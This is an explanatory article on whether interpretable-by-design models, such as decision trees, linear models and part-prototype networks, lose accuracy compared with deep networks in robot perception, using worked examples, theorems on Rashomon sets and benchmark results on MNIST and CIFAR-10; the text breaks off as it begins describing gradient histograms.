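# The performance cost of interpretable-by-design models in complex robotic perception

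## What interpretable by design means, and how robot perception is scored

A machine-learning model is interpretable by design, or transparent, when a person can follow from its structure how it reached an output. A short decision tree is the usual example, because a person can read down its branches to the answer. Much of modern robot perception relies instead on deep neural networks, which pass camera or laser data through many layers of learned arithmetic. These are called black-box models because people cannot follow that arithmetic directly. On hard perception tasks, such as recognising objects in a crowded bin or labelling a street scene, transparent models have tended to score lower than black-box ones. The size of the gap depends on which models count as transparent and how performance is measured.

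### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that no all-purpose definition is possible because what helps a user differs between fields. Rudin's working description is a model "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the problem. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, proposed a test that compares two answers. For the first, the model processes an input and its answer is translated into human terms. For the second, the input is translated into human terms and a person works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that person if the two answers match for every input. Interpretability in this sense depends on the user and comes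 in degrees, since the answers may match for only some inputs.

The same test is hard to apply to images. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^100 forms (about 10^30), so nobody can check agreement case by case. Barbiero and colleagues address this by replacing the pixels with a much smaller set of meaningful variables that keeps the information the task needs. In a table of medical measurements, someone has already chosen those variables, but for a camera image, finding them is most of the difficulty.

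Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain the outputs of a trained black-box model without changing the model. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it matched the original computation everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin's image example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected a prediction. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly the same, so they showed where the evidence was but not how the model used it.

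*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a method as intrinsic if its readable components lie on the computation path, so that changing them changes the output. This definition also applies to vision. A post-hoc heat map does not meet it, because deleting the map leaves the prediction unchanged. Post-hoc methods are still useful. Even with a transparent model, somebody has to convey the relevant result to whoever needs it, as *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, points out.

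*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides transparency into three properties, and a model can have one without the others. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in the model in reasonable time. A linear formula with four weights qualifies, but one with forty thousand does not, although the arithmetic is equally simple. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning of its own, as when a node in a medical decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has collected yet, whereas deep learning offers no comparable guarantee.

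A model is therefore not interpretable just because of the family it belongs to. Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and makes this point most strongly about linear models, which many people assume are readable. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights mean something only if the features do. To get near the accuracy of deep networks, linear models often need heavily engineered features, computed from the raw data in elaborate ways, and they then lose decomposability. If a classifier uses three thousand image statistics, each a normalised count of edge directions in a small window, a person learns little from knowing that statistic 1,812 has a weight of 0.7. Weights also depend on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination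 and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

Using raw pixels as inputs does not make a linear vision model interpretable either. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a single pixel in isolation gives no useful clue to the decision. In vision, inputs that are informative on their own are hard to read.

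### What a robot's perception has to deliver

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Perception, the seeing part, turns raw sensor signals into statements about what is present and where, and the planner can only be as good as those statements.

Robot perception produces several kinds of output. A label names what an image or region contains. A mask marks the exact pixels that belong to something. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, such as road or pedestrian, while instance segmentation also separates one mug from the mug beside it. *Deep Learning Perspective of Scene Understanding in Autonomous Robots* (Maham and Tashfa, 2025) connects this distinction with grasping in clutter. A 6D pose gives an object's position and orientation, with three numbers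 for each, and a gripper usually needs one to grasp an object. Maps record the shape of the surroundings over a longer period, so that the robot can locate itself and plan a route.

Robot perception is fairly easy when one known object sits on a plain, well-lit table. In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan (2026) attributes the difficulty in other settings to missing information: objects hide one another, the future is not yet observable, some things were absent from the training data, and sensors degrade or disagree. Mohan reports that corrupted inputs can lower the segmentation quality of leading systems that combine cameras with LiDAR (laser ranging) by 5 to 16 percentage points. When information is missing, models often make errors with high confidence, and the errors carry into planning. Mohan also says that much of today's reliability comes from removing uncertainty beforehand, through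 bounded environments, fixed lists of object types and clean, calibrated sensors.

Lighting and clutter cause problems for robot perception even in simulation. The tests of *CLARO* (2026), a system that plans grasps in piles of objects, include rendered scenes with strong shadows, colour casts and shiny highlights, all of which make recognition harder. When a search failed to find the target object, CLARO's planner searched again in 87% of cases instead of abandoning the target, since the object was usually underneath something.

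Robot perception also has to be fast. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection runs on each camera frame at about 30 frames a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, and the flight controller below it runs at about 200 cycles a second. *Co-GLANCE* (2026), which pairs a drone with a ground robot, first used a large vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) to find the obstructions in a scene. That pipeline took more than 13 seconds per frame, so the project trained a small onboard model to reproduce the large model's outputs in real time.

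### From pixels to features

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network, long the standard deep network for vision, slides small grids of weights called filters across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. If every row of a three-by-three filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is zero on a uniform patch. On a patch that goes from brightness 10 in the left column to 200 in the right column, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. A person can see from the weights why this filter responds to vertical edges.

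A network applies many such filters, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and then applies more filters. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. The part of the image that can influence a given value, called its receptive field, grows in later layers. Two stacked three-by-three layers, for example, cover five by five pixels. Transformers, a newer design, compare all patches of the image with one another, so even an early value may depend on the entire image.

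The backbone, the large learned part of the network, outputs a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers, often hundreds, called features. A much smaller final part turns these features into labels, masks or poses. Nobody chooses what the features stand for. Training makes small adjustments to millions of weights until the final answers come out right, and the features are whatever helped produce those answers. The edge filter is readable because it is one step with nine weights on raw pixels, whereas a feature forty layers up has no name and results from an enormous number of such steps.

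### Fully transparent pipelines and partly transparent networks

Transparent perception methods differ in where their readable part begins. In a fully transparent pipeline, a person can read every step from sensor data to output. The main example in robotics is geometric matching, which compares measured surface points with a stored model of a known object and searches for the position and orientation that fit best. Detecting printed markers and fitting lines or planes to laser points are also fully transparent. So are the classical models that Mumuni and Mumuni call white-box, including linear models, additive models (which give each input its own curve and sum the results) and decision trees, provided the models are small and their inputs are quantities a person understands.

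A partly transparent network is a deep network whose last steps a person can read but whose backbone remains opaque. The common families are part-prototype networks, which compare patches of a new image with stored patches from training images, and concept bottlenecks, which predict through a layer of named attributes such as wing colour. Mumuni and Mumuni make nearly the same distinction, reserving "inherently interpretable" for models that are readable without special design effort and using "ante-hoc" for networks with some explanation built in. Researchers usually call both "interpretable by design". Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort such networks into five families and explicitly treat the readable modules separately from the image backbones beneath them.

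The backbone still matters when the final layer is simple. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, point out that a match between two patches does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise too faint for a person to notice to photographs of birds. A part-prototype network still named the species correctly, but it matched a stored bird's head to a bird's stomach with high similarity. Its explanation was absurd, even though the final sum was as easy to read as before.

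Some designs are hard to classify. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) modifies the multiplication step throughout a network so that the entire computation for any one image x equals a single linear map, output = W(x) · x. Displaying the relevant row of W as a picture shows how much each pixel contributed. This summary is exact and includes the backbone, which is more than part prototypes offer. But W changes with every image, and a deep network still produces it, so nobody can read off in advance what the model will do with the next image. The design therefore fits better, though imperfectly, among the partly transparent networks.

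### Why roboticists want to read perception

The most practical reason is fault-finding. When a robot drops a part, an engineer wants to know whether it misjudged the part's position or planned a bad grip. *Guardian* (2025), a vision-language model that judges whether a robot's manipulation has failed, writes out a description of the scene and an analysis before its verdict. Its developers reviewed 300 samples from three datasets and used these written steps to find where each wrong verdict first went wrong, which a yes-or-no answer alone would not have allowed. Perception accounted for 75%, 68% and 93% of the errors. The written steps still come from a black-box model, though, so they can show that the description was wrong but not why.

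Readable structure also helps people predict failures. An engineer who knows that a geometric matcher needs a certain amount of visible surface can predict before deployment that it will fail on a part that lies mostly under another. With a backbone, the engineer must rely on test results and hope that the next scene resembles the test set. Safety arguments draw on both predicting failures and diagnosing them. Mumuni and Mumuni say that explanations help developers find behaviour that breaks safety requirements before a system goes into use, and help investigators establish afterwards why it failed. These motives are not specific to robots, but they are stronger for robots because a robot can hurt someone. Whether readability must reduce accuracy is a separate and disputed question.

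### Accuracy and mIoU

Classification accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. If it labels 870 of 1,000 images correctly, its accuracy is 87%. The score suits tasks with one answer per image.

The usual score for labelling every pixel is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the model's output and the correct answer (the intersection), divided by the number that have it in at least one of them (the union). The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. For example, suppose an image of 100 pixels has 80 of road, 16 of car and 4 of pedestrian. The model labels 2 road pixels as car, 2 car pixels as road and 3 pedestrian pixels as road, and gets the rest right.

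| Class | Correct answer | Model's output | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 0.92 |
| Car | 16 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The mean of the three values is 0.65, so the mIoU is 65%. Pixel accuracy for the same output is 93%, because road fills most of the picture and the model labels road well. mIoU counts every class equally, so missing most of a pedestrian lowers it a lot. Benchmarks normally add up the pixels over all test images before dividing, so that one odd picture does not dominate the score.

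Researchers compare mIoU scores in percentage points and treat a difference of a few points as meaningful. Mohan reports gains of 3.0 and 5.2 points over the strongest comparable methods for labelling LiDAR scans with little training data, and gains of up to 14.6 points on hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than ordinary photographs.

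## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

Researchers have long disagreed about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because the two sides use "interpretable" for different kinds of models.

### The two positions

People usually argue for a trade-off with a chart that plots accuracy against interpretability. Accuracy falls as interpretability rises, from deep networks to rule sets, decision trees and linear models. Mumuni and Mumuni include a version of this chart and attribute the slope to capacity, since large networks can pick up patterns in high-dimensional data that simple models miss. They note in the caption that the low accuracy scores for simple models assume complex problems, and that the same models are competitive on simpler ones.

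Some researchers in robotics and neighbouring fields assume that interpretability costs performance. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the rigidity of interpretable designs often compromises performance when several learning agents interact, and they recommend post-hoc methods instead. Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025), in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, think a fully interpretable driving system is probably impractical, and suggest black-box perception with interpretable decision rules on top. Both are position papers that present specialists' expectations and do not measure the difference in performance.

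Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be interpretable. Rudin mainly criticises the best-known chart of this trade-off, which the US defence research agency DARPA published in 2016 when it announced its explainable AI programme. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Rudin also questions whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

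Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, find no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They say that many techniques gain interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest vision benchmarks. The vision techniques they cite are mostly networks with a readable final stage, such as part-prototype networks and concept bottlenecks.

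In the same survey, Rudin and colleagues concede that sparsity, which means using very few terms or rules, almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, and that neural networks currently have an advantage over other approaches on raw data such as images. For images, they therefore want a readable model to show its intermediate steps visually, whereas for tables they prefer a calculation that a person can follow in full. The two camps thus hardly disagree about fully transparent models on raw images, and their dispute is mainly over partly transparent networks and whether these are readable enough to count as interpretable.

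### The price of interpretability

Since nobody agrees on a definition of interpretability, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, leave it open. They assume only that somebody can sort models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data. Let H be all the models that a learning method may choose from, let H_I be the readable ones among them, and let R(h) be the share of new cases that model h gets wrong. The price of interpretability is then

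price = (lowest R(h) in H_I) − (lowest R(h) in H).

Restricting the choice to interpretable models cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because every interpretable model also belongs to H, the full set of models. There is no loss when some interpretable model is as accurate as the best model in H. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, allows a tolerance, so that the loss is negligible if at least one interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best. The definition of the loss doesn't determine whether such a model exists, and Fazelpour warns against assuming a loss in advance.

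Suppose a robot sorts bolts from pins using two readings, length and finish. A readable model may test only one reading, once. Two batches each contain 100 parts of every combination of length and finish.

| Reading | Bolts per 100 parts, batch A | Bolts per 100 parts, batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Long, shiny | 90 | 90 |
| Long, dull | 90 | 10 |
| Short, shiny | 10 | 10 |
| Short, dull | 10 | 90 |

In batch A, the rule "long means bolt" is wrong for 10% of parts. No model can do better from these readings, because even the best guess in each row is wrong 10 times in 100, so using a one-question rule doesn't reduce accuracy. In batch B, the best unrestricted model also has a 10% error, since it can answer "bolt" for long shiny parts and short dull ones. But every one-question rule is wrong half the time (100 of the 200 long parts are bolts), so requiring one lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

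If the readable models can use two successive tests, a tree with four leaves reaches 10% on batch B and the loss in accuracy falls back to zero. The loss therefore depends on the task and on what counts as readable. Images resemble batch B on a far larger scale. Nearly all the evidence lies in combinations of pixels, and a tree that tests thousands of pixels is no longer readable.

Even if the best possible readable model is less accurate than the best possible model of any kind, a learning method working from limited data may not find either one. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the allowed set could reach. Estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong member of the set, usually by overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. Suppose the full set could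 reach 8% error but overfitting adds 5 points, while the readable set could reach 10% and overfitting adds 1. The trained readable model then has 11% error and the other has 13%, although the best possible readable model is 2 points worse than the best possible model overall. More training data reduces overfitting, so this 2-point disadvantage starts to show. Readable models should therefore gain less from reduced overfitting on large image collections than on a medical table with a few hundred rows.

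### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin explains why interpretability so often requires no loss of accuracy by considering how many models perform almost equally well. The models whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the best, say one percentage point, form the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people describe the same crime differently. Rudin argues that finite data often permit a large and varied Rashomon set, which "probably contains interpretable models".

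*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which a family of simple models probably contains a good one. One theorem treats the simple models as a random draw from the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a draw of 526 has more than a 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the draw has to contain 5,156. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that this set-up is artificial, because nobody chooses a family of simple models at random. In their measurements on decision trees seven levels deep, even a "large" share of good models was only around 10^-39. At that share, the random draw would need more than 10^39 simple models, so this theorem does not explain why interpretable models do well on real data.

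Another, more useful theorem of theirs assumes that for every good complex model there is a simple model that gives similar outputs, and that small changes in output cause only small changes in loss (the penalty for errors). Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain several simple models. The proof works by packing balls of a fixed radius into the Rashomon set without overlap. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

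The argument now depends on the closeness assumption, which is often reasonable for tabular data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that a boosted ensemble, which adds up many small trees, is equivalent to one deeper tree, and they often find that a tree about five levels deep performs similarly on such data. The assumption is much harder to defend for images. Semenova and colleagues list a standard guarantee for approximating a smooth function by one that is constant on each of N regions, as a decision tree is. The error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving it takes 2^d times as many regions, which is about a thousand times as many for ten inputs and about 10^30 times as many for the hundred pixels of a ten-by-ten image. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real images have structure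 that a cleverer simple model might use, but it gives no reason to expect a small tree near every good image classifier.

The paper conjectures that real datasets meet these conditions, and it tests the conjecture on 38 tabular datasets. Where the share of good models was largest, five common algorithms scored within about 5 points of one another on the training data, and the models also generalized to new data. These results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The paper also cautions that the seven-level trees used to measure the share may not suit images.

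### Noisy outcomes

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the existence of so many equally good models to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner will be arrested within two years depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so no model can predict it perfectly from a table of past facts.

The argument begins with the effect of label noise on the loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The model then appears to be wrong on 23% (a fifth of the 95% it had right, plus four fifths of the 5% it had wrong). If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance of the loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. Results on a training sample become a poorer guide to results on new data, and complex models overfit. An analyst who checks models on held-out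 data notices this and moves to a simpler family, in which a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Label noise raises the variance of the loss | Theorem, for several kinds of noise |
| Higher variance makes overfitting worse | Theorem about an upper limit on the training–test gap; experiments agree |
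| The analyst moves to a simpler family | Assumption about behaviour; simulations with trees agree |
| A larger fraction of the simpler family is good | Theorem for decision trees under stated assumptions; measurements on 19 datasets |
| An even simpler, readable model is among the good ones | Theorem if the closeness assumption holds; conjecture for real data |

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and that they lack a tight set of theoretical bounds. Their argument still implies that readable models should do best where the outcome is uncertain.

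Object recognition is mostly different, because whether a photograph shows a mug does not depend on future events, and a careful person can usually tell by looking. Annotators make mistakes, which count as noise in the theorems, but a robot still needs the correct answer when the label is wrong, and better annotation would remove much of this noise.

One of the 2023 theorems puts a number on the difference. It limits how often two nearly best models can disagree, on average, given the error L of the best model and the tolerance θ that defines the Rashomon set:

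average disagreement ≤ 2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ.

If good models are those with an error rate within one percentage point of the best, they may disagree on up to 43% of cases when the best error rate is 28%, which is typical of loan-default data. When the best error rate is 1%, the limit is about 6%. Good models therefore have to behave much alike on clean data, which leaves less room for an interpretable model that reaches its answers differently.

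Clean labels do not rule out a simple model. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which has little noise but on which almost any method does well because the classes lie far apart. They also describe the opposite case, where a complicated function produces the labels without noise. The Rashomon set, meaning the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, can then be extremely small. Recognising half-hidden objects in a bin seems closer to this second case, since the image usually determines the answer but the rule connecting them is very complicated, though no theorem establishes this. The noise argument explains fairly well why simple models do well on tabular data, but it gives little reason to expect the same in robot perception, so Rudin's claim about vision has to rest on experiments with particular networks.

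### Tables and sensor data

In a table, each column has its own meaning, such as a patient's age or the number of missed payments. The best-documented comparison on such data uses credit records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not expect a readable model to be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues later tested several kinds of model on the data, which have 23 columns. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, boosted trees 72.3% and a random forest (an average over many trees) 69.7%. A readable model that adds up a few small sub-scores reached 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which an algorithm found in about eight seconds, scored about 72%. These scores are averages that varied by roughly two points across test splits, so the ranking means little,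 but the readable models showed no loss of accuracy.

On other tabular datasets, interpretable models are modestly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. A difference of that size may matter to a drug developer, but it is much smaller than the DARPA chart suggests. The gap also depends on the choice of datasets. According to Rudin and colleagues, algorithms differ so little on ordinary tabular data that researchers have had to assemble special "hard" collections to tell them apart. These comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether newer models for tabular data have pulled ahead.

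Rudin's 2018 claim about tables applies to structured data "with meaningful features", which sensor data lack. If a robot received a table listing the size, shape and position of every object in view, a short rule list might choose the right object as accurately as a network, but producing that table from sensor data is the perception problem.

This also explains how a partly transparent network can lose almost no accuracy. Its readable set, H_I, contains deep networks whose final stage must take a certain form, while the backbone is free to learn whatever features make that form work. Such a constraint may reduce accuracy very little because it restricts little of the computation. For vision, Dziugaite and colleagues suggest an even looser constraint, which counts a network as readable if people find the image regions it highlights sensible. A small loss under a loose constraint is good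 news for anyone who wants that kind of readability, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose if its whole path from pixels to answer had to be readable.

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues write that interpretability is probably unnecessary where a person can check or correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of a heart on a scan. They do want it for self-driving cars, because a crash caused by the vision system needs an explanation. Most robots are like self-driving cars in that they act on each segmented image before anyone has looked at it.

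### Costs that come from training and comparison

An interpretable model can score badly even when interpretability itself doesn't reduce accuracy, because the training method may have failed to find a good model. In one example from Rudin and colleagues, the 1984 tree-building algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4% on a small standard dataset. CART chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier splits. GOSDT, a 2020 algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 leaves and 73.2% accuracy. CART's loss of nearly 4 points came from its search method, but anyone who had tried only CART would have blamed decision trees.

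The limits of better search matter for perception. In 2021 the best methods of this kind could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of inputs. An ordinary camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so even if an accurate small tree over pixels existed, these methods could not find it in practice. Dziugaite and colleagues point out more generally that adding a constraint can make an easy learning problem intractable. In their example, it is feasible to learn a larger logical formula that fits the data, but requiring a simple formula makes the problem infeasible.

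Partly transparent networks avoid that search because they train much as other networks do. But Rudin wrote in 2018 that part-prototype networks were harder to train than ordinary ones, since researchers had spent years developing tricks for the ordinary ones. A comparison can also put a readable network at a disadvantage if it gets less tuning or uses an older backbone. Suppose a readable network scores 80%, a black-box network with the same backbone scores 81%, and a newer black-box network scores 88%. A robotics company choosing a product would notice the 8-point gap to the newest model, but only 1 point of it comes from the readable final stage, provided that someone could fit the same stage to the newer backbone without a larger loss.

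Readability may also raise accuracy over the life of a project, a point Rudin emphasizes. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting those brought much larger gains. In a similar case from vision, a network trained on X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin says an interpretable model would have revealed this, but so would a post-hoc explanation, so image models can get some of the benefit without any constraint on the network. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed, and they can measure any accuracy lost to a readable design only if the models compared have the same backbone, training data and tuning effort.

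## Why readable models struggle on raw images

Linear models, decision trees and rule lists work well on tables, where a column such as age means the same thing in every row. An image can be stored as a table with one column per pixel, but those columns have no stable meaning. A pixel with a brightness of 200 could belong to a white mug, a reflection on a black mug or the wall behind them. If the camera moves slightly, the mug covers different columns. If someone switches off a lamp and the pixel's brightness drops to 120, a tree that splits on that pixel at 150 sends the same mug down a different branch.

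Readable models struggle even with the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are centred and of similar size. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) reports accuracies of 80% for a single decision tree, 96% for XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees) and 98% for a convolutional network. SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs, ranked different pixels as most useful for each model, because individual pixels are not enough to tell digits apart. The convolutional network's important pixels also varied between images of the same digit, since the same pen stroke falls on different pixels in each image.

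A linear model has one weight per pixel for each class. Laid out as a picture, the weights form a template, and the class score measures how well the image matches it. This works if the object always appears in the same place at the same size. If ships can appear anywhere, the best single template for "ship" is a blur of ships in every position, and it may capture little more than the blue that usually surrounds them.

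### Two bright pixels in a strip of eight

The difficulty with position appears even in a strip of eight pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The task is to detect whether the strip contains two bright pixels side by side. Of the 256 possible strips, 201 contain such a pair.

No linear model can do this. Such a model adds up the weights of the bright pixels and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. It has to answer yes when only pixels 1 and 2 are bright, and also when only 3 and 4 are, so

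w₁ + w₂ > t and w₃ + w₄ > t, which gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ > 2t.

The model must output no when only pixels 1 and 3 are bright and when only pixels 2 and 4 are bright, so the same four weights can total at most 2t. No set of weights can meet both conditions, so more training data would not help.

A rule list can detect two adjacent bright pixels in a row of eight with seven rules. The first answers yes if pixels 1 and 2 are both bright, the second if 2 and 3 are, and so on up to 7 and 8. If no rule applies, the answer is no. Each rule is easy to read, but the list doesn't encode that all seven are the same rule at different positions.

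A decision tree tests one pixel at a time and needs to be larger than a rule list. A tree that tests the strip from left to right, stopping once the answer is certain, has 67 leaves. Testing pixel 2 first and choosing the later pixels with equal care reduces this to 23. The number of leaves grows quickly with the length of the strip, because a tree can safely return "no" only after finding a dark pixel in every neighbouring pair, and many different combinations of dark pixels meet that condition. For 32 pixels, a rule list needs 31 rules, while any tree that is always right needs more than 7,700 leaves.

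A convolution filter with the two weights 1 and 1 solves the same task at any length, because it computes the same sum at every position:

| | |
|---|---|
| Strip | 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Sums of neighbours | 1 1 1 2 1 0 1 |
| Largest sum | 2 |

The answer is yes if the largest sum exceeds 1.5. This detector consists of two weights and a threshold, whether the strip has eight pixels or eight thousand. It is completely readable, so reusing a filter does not explain why deep networks are opaque.

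Reuse also reduces the amount of training data a model needs. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* for an artificial image made of k patches with d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise. The other patches contain only noise, and the network must distinguish the pattern from its negative. The number of training examples needed grows roughly as k + d for a convolutional network. It grows at least as fast as kd for a network with separate weights for each patch, and at least as fast as k²d for one that connects every input to every unit, because that network must both locate the patches and learn the pattern separately in each. With 64 patches of 16 numbers, these expressions equal 80, 1,024 and 65,536. They leave out constants, so they show relative growth, not actual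 sample sizes.

The theorem covers small networks with one hidden layer and doesn't directly apply to trees. But an ordinary decision tree trained on pixels also can't apply what it learns at one position to another, so it probably has a similar handicap.

In two dimensions, the number of cases grows quickly. A 2 × 2 pixel pattern fits into a 32 × 32 pixel image in 31 × 31 = 961 places. If the square's sides can be two to eight pixels long, there are 5,516 combinations of place and size. Allowing twelve angles and five levels of brightness raises the total to about 331,000, and each combination might need its own rule. Partly hidden patterns add more cases. Convolution deals only with position, so a network still needs additional filters, more layers or varied training images to cope with size and angle.

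### Accuracy on small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard test for image classifiers. It has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues trained several kinds of decision tree on the usual 50,000 training images, tuned their settings by cross-validation, and tested them on the other 10,000. They did the same for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing.

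They also developed two "soft" trees, which send each image down every branch at once in different proportions. For every question, one tree takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, while the other first applies a small convolution filter to the image. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of their best model of each kind and of the best published network they cite.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
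|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree (CART) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 30.5 |
| Random forest | 94.2 | 84.4 | 43.0 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97.7 | 90.8 | 55.4 |
| Soft tree, weighted sums | 98.6 | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Soft tree, convolution filters | 98.9 | 92.2 | 68.6 |
| Best network cited | 99.9 | 96.9 | 99.5 |

The single tree is the only model in the table that a person could plausibly read in full, and its accuracy falls from 86% on centred digits to 30% on photographs. The ensembles are more accurate, but they combine too many trees for anyone to follow.

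The 99.5% comes from a transformer that had already trained on other images, so it exaggerates the advantage of using a network. Small networks trained only on CIFAR-10 are a fairer comparison. The starting network in *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network for CIFAR-10* (2026) had six convolutional layers and 552,874 parameters. It scored 79.5% on 5,000 test images after training on 25,000, half as many as the trees had. *Exploring the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for Small Natural-Image Classification Without Augmentation* (2025) reports 77.2% for a simple convolutional network trained for 25 passes through the images, without the shifted or mirrored copies that researchers often add. An ordinary small network is thus 45 to 50 percentage points more accurate than a single tree.

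Linear models do about as badly as single trees. *Deep Forest* (2017) reports CIFAR-10 scores of 37.3% for logistic regression, a linear classifier, 50.2% for a random forest, and 93.6% for ResNet, a deep convolutional network whose score the paper took from earlier work. The same table gives only 16.3% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also uses a weighted sum of the inputs but is trained by a different criterion. The SVM was probably poorly tuned, since logistic regression scored more than twice as high with the same kind of formula.

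Putting filters inside a soft tree recovers part of the lost accuracy, about 15 points. The tree also has to be large. Increasing the number of leaves from 16 to 1,024 raised the filter version's average accuracy from 58% to 68%. Bertsimas and colleagues consider even their most complex trees much easier to interpret than deep networks, because every question applies directly to the original image. But a soft tree spreads its decision over many leaves. In a tree with 256 leaves, the 50 most important ones accounted for half the decision for only 44% of images. Penalizing this spread raised that share to 83% and lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 66.1%, but a person would still have to follow dozens of paths to account for one answer.

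The same models did much better at telling men from women in a set of face photographs. A single tree reached 85%, XGBoost 96% and the tree with filters 97%. The task is easier because there are only two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The position of the faces probably helped too. Some of the tree's questions had large weights over the eyes and others over the nose and mouth, which is useful only if those features are in about the same place in every picture.

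### Gradient histograms with a linear classifier

Before deep networks took over, researchers dealt with these problems by designing better inputs. They wrote formulas that turned the pixels into features less sensitive to position and lighting, and passed those features to a simple classifier. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, was among the most popular. A typical version works as follows:

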